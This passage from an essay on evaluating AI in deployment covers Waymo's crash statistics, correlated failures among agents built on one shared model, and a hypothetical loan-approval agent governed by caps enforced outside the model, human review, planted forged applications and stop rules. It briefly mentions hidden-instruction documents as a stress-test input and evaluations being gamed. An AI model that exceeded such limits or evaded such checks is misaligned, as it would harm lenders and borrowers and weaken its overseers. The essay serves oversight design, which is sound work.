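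Both facts can be true, because a rare condition barely affects an average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely as a human driver to injure someone there. If they had 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be 81.9%.

Counting crashes in closures separately would not have helped much either. On the same assumption, 270 million miles include only 2,700 miles of closures. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, cars 100 times worse would average 0.27 crashes over those 2,700 miles, with a 76% chance of having none. To find the danger, the company would have to study near misses or test the cars on fake closures on a track.

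The average is still probably the best evidence available to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a human driver on a city street, though Waymo produced it. It is nearly useless to a regulator deciding whether the cars can handle roadworks on a freeway. California's order fitted the evidence fairly well, since it stopped the doubtful use on freeways and let the cars keep driving on city streets.

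### When many systems fail together

Several Waymo cars entered the closure. Cars that run the same software may all misread the same barrier, whereas a human driver's misreading affects only one car. AI agents that different companies build on one model may also all make the same mistake.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this problem mathematically. The basic point follows from a standard formula. If each of n agents has losses with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread around their average), and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' losses, the variance of the average loss per agent is

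σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Using 100 uncorrelated agents reduces the variance to a hundredth of one agent's. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.307 of one agent's, and adding more agents can't bring it below 0.3. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this shared risk, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative and don't measure how large the risk is today.

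To test for shared failure, evaluators could give many systems the same bad input at once, such as a false price feed or a document with hidden instructions, and measure the total damage. They could also run two companies' agents on the same set of bad cases. Suppose each agent wrongly accepts 2% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.04% of the cases. If both accept 1.5%, the second agent catches only a quarter of the first agent's mistakes and is a poor backup.

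The nearest established practice is the supervisory stress test, in which regulators test many banks against the same scenario. An AI version would be harder to organize, because no company can run its competitors' agents, and companies may not know which model their suppliers use.

### An AI agent that approves loans

A hypothetical example shows how the methods can be used together. A lender has $10 million of capital above its required minimum and wants an AI agent to approve small-business loans. The vendor tested the agent on 20,000 old loans and found that it predicted defaults better than experienced loan officers. The agent predicts that 4% of new borrowers will default, and the lender usually loses 60% of a loan that defaults.

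The lender starts by writing down what the agent is permitted to do. The agent may approve new loans of up to $100,000 to firms that are at least two years old, in the two states where the old loans were made. It may refer an application to a loan officer but may not refuse one. The lender needs to check that last rule in practice, because if officers turn down nearly every referred application after a two-minute look, the agent is effectively refusing loans.

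The lender then caps the agent's total lending at $50 million, whatever the model predicts. The payment system enforces the cap, so the agent can't exceed it. This follows *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, which holds that every limit on an agent should depend on some mechanism other than the model's output. Ignoring interest income, the lender would use up its spare capital only if a third of the loans defaulted (10 ÷ (50 × 0.6)). Without a cap, a confident agent might lend $200 million, and a default rate of 8.3%, only about twice the forecast, would use it up.

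The lender also lists who earns more when the agent lends more. Suppose brokers receive 2% of each loan they bring in, the sales manager earns a bonus for volume, and the vendor charges for each approval. If an $80,000 loan defaults, the broker still collects $1,600, while the lender loses $48,000. Brokers will soon learn what the agent approves, as bankers did with S&P's software. The lender could hold back half the commission until the borrower has made a year of payments and pay the vendor for each application, approved or not.

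A broker's easiest trick might be a forged bank statement, which an officer can catch by calling the bank. Srivastava breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that it causes harm × average size of the harm

Suppose the agent misses a forgery in 0.5% of applications, officers' calls fail to catch 20% of those, and each one that gets through costs $48,000. The expected loss is $48 per application. A new model that missed half as many forgeries would reduce it to $24. If officers stopped making the calls because the agent seemed so reliable, it would rise to $240. The vendor's test on old loans measures none of this. (Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested whether the full method improves decisions.)

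Each time an officer overrules the agent, the lender should therefore log what the agent recommended, what the officer saw, the officer's reason, and how the loan turned out. It should log increases in the cap the same way, since managers under pressure may find it easier to raise a limit than to obey it. Officers who never overrule the agent leave no entries to evaluate, so the lender should also plant 20 forged applications among the real ones each month and count how many the officers catch.

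Next, the lender looks for a scenario it wouldn't survive. In a recession, other lenders that use the same model stop renewing loans at the same time, so firms that counted on refinancing can't pay. Suppose 15% of the agent's loans rest on forged statements and 80% of those default, along with 20% of the honest borrowers. The overall default rate is 29%, and the lender loses $8.7 million, which it can survive. But in a recession it may also recover less from each failed firm. If it loses 75% of each defaulted loan, the loss is $10.9 million, more than its spare capital. Lowering the cap to $45 million would bring the loss down to $9.8 million, and the lender can work this out without estimating the chance of a recession.

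The lender releases the agent in stages, with officers approving every loan at first. Here it faces a problem that Utah's acne pilot doesn't have, because loans can take years to go bad. A clean record after two months says almost nothing about defaults, so the agent's freedom should grow with the age of its loans as well as their number. Missed payments in the first six months give an earlier warning. The lender decides in advance which results will stop the agent:

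| Result | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| The agent makes a loan outside its permitted use | Stops the agent until staff find the cause |
| At least 18 of the first 500 borrowers miss a payment within six months, when the lender expected 10 | Stops new loans |
| Officers miss more than two of the 20 planted forgeries | Returns to having two officers approve each loan |
| The vendor replaces the model | Goes back to the first stage |

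If the true rate of missed payments is 2%, as the lender expects, bad luck will trigger the second rule only about 1% of the time. If the rate is 4%, the rule will stop the agent about 70% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more bad agents but also stop more good ones. The person who applies these rules shouldn't get a bonus for volume, and the sales manager shouldn't be able to overrule them.

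### Objections to testing use

The loan example is simple because its author chose the scenario. Real disasters often come from scenarios nobody wrote down, and testers see too few of them to estimate their probability. After n independent trials with no disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, so a lender would need three million loans without a disaster to show that one strikes fewer than one loan in a million. Even that many may be weak evidence if the lender made them all in good years, because loans made under the same economic conditions aren't independent trials.

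The cap is a partial answer, because it limits the damage from causes the lender never thought of. It works for money, which a lender can count, but helps much less against an agent that could leak every customer's records in a minute. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harms, because detection comes too late. An institution may then have to withhold the permission altogether, without having measured the risk.

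Developers also can't see every use of their models. The maker of the lender's underlying model may not know the lender exists. The developer can test common uses and publish the conditions it tested, but the lender has to examine its own brokers and officers. Many small firms can't afford much of this work. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford called cost a significant barrier to evaluation.

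The amount of testing should therefore depend on the stakes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the model tests that EU law requires, suggests starting with a test that takes few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the result is worrying or unclear. One such starting test, for hacking, shows a model the lines of code that contain a flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even then probably can't find one by itself, though this depends on the testers having drawn out its full ability. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours could likewise stop after writing a page and trying the chatbot out for an afternoon.

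Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. Harm that builds up over months may be visible only to someone who reads the conversations, which can include things people have told no one else. Palia and colleagues list alternatives, such as studies with volunteers, records with the names removed, and totals without individual records. Each loses some information. With volunteers, for example, if 1% of users are in serious trouble and only 5% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 20% of other users, researchers will find trouble in only about 0.25% of the conversations they read. Utah asks companies to report how their tools performed and doesn't collect identifiable patient records, which protects patients but makes it harder for the state to spot a case that the company misjudged.

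Institutions can also game evaluations of AI in use. A company that needs 100 good prescriptions can begin with the 100 easiest patients. A lender can tell its officers which week the planted forgeries will arrive. Measuring real outcomes makes gaming harder but not impossible, since a lender can hide a default for a while by lending the borrower enough to make the next payment. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor, and says it checks the key figures itself.

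A subtler problem is that people measure what is easy to measure. New York City requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the same workshop that advocates asked why and were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A company could pass every required audit with a tool that rejects most disabled applicants. Palia and colleagues propose a record of what a test can support, but warn that it could become "compliance theater" if institutions reward people for filling it in. They want "insufficient evidence" to remain an acceptable answer.

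These objections weaken the case for relying only on evaluations of use, but most of them also apply to evaluations of the model. Rare disasters are just as rare in laboratory tests, and those tests don't reveal what brokers will do. They are, however, more private and usually cheaper.

### Who should run the tests

The people best placed to evaluate a use of AI are often the ones with most to gain from a good result. In the loan example, the vendor knows the model, and the lender knows its staff and borrowers. Neither can see how many other lenders depend on the same model, but a bank supervisor could find out. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly proposes that the organizations that deploy AI assess particular uses, but not risks to the whole system. It also argues that firms lack independence and often the relevant expertise, so governments should push them to bring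 in outsiders, including in deciding which risks to tackle.

Outside evaluators need access, which companies usually control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law for the most advanced AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. An evaluator inside a laboratory could see how staff use an unreleased model, which warnings managers overrule, and what happens to tests with inconvenient results. METR had this kind of access when it studied Anthropic's research speed, but on Anthropic's terms. A legal right to these companies' records would be a real improvement, but it would reveal much less about hospitals and lenders, where much of the harm from using AI would occur.

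David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase can mean that large companies obtain rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This worry is reasonable, because a $2 million evaluation is 0.01% of revenue for a company that sells $20 billion a year and 20% for one that sells $10 million. But the plan is aimed at companies with the most advanced models, and few start-ups are among them. The danger would grow if lawmakers extended the requirements to everyone who builds on those models. Mougan and colleagues suggest weighing a test's burden against the company's size.

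Capture can also mean that evaluators come to see things as the company does. Someone who works in a laboratory every day, depends on its staff for explanations, and might like a job there has reasons to be lenient. The field is small enough for such ties to be common. One contributor to the article by Mougan and colleagues declared an equity interest in Irregular, the contractor that built the cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked real organizations. Disclosing such an interest is proper and doesn't imply that the article is biased. A law that puts evaluators inside companies should also specify who pays them, how long they stay, and whether they can publish without permission. If the company decides all of this, the evaluators will have little more independence than its own staff.

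A government evaluator can have mixed aims too. Utah's AI office is supposed to protect the public and foster innovation, and it both approves pilots and audits them. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That addressed the immediate safety concern, but not what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

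The board had the expertise and independence that effective challenge requires, but it is only advisory and couldn't make the state act. Utah has since given critics a larger role. A working group from the board now meets the office regularly to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators will examine new ones before the state approves them. The office must approve those evaluators, and the state still decides whether to start or stop a pilot.
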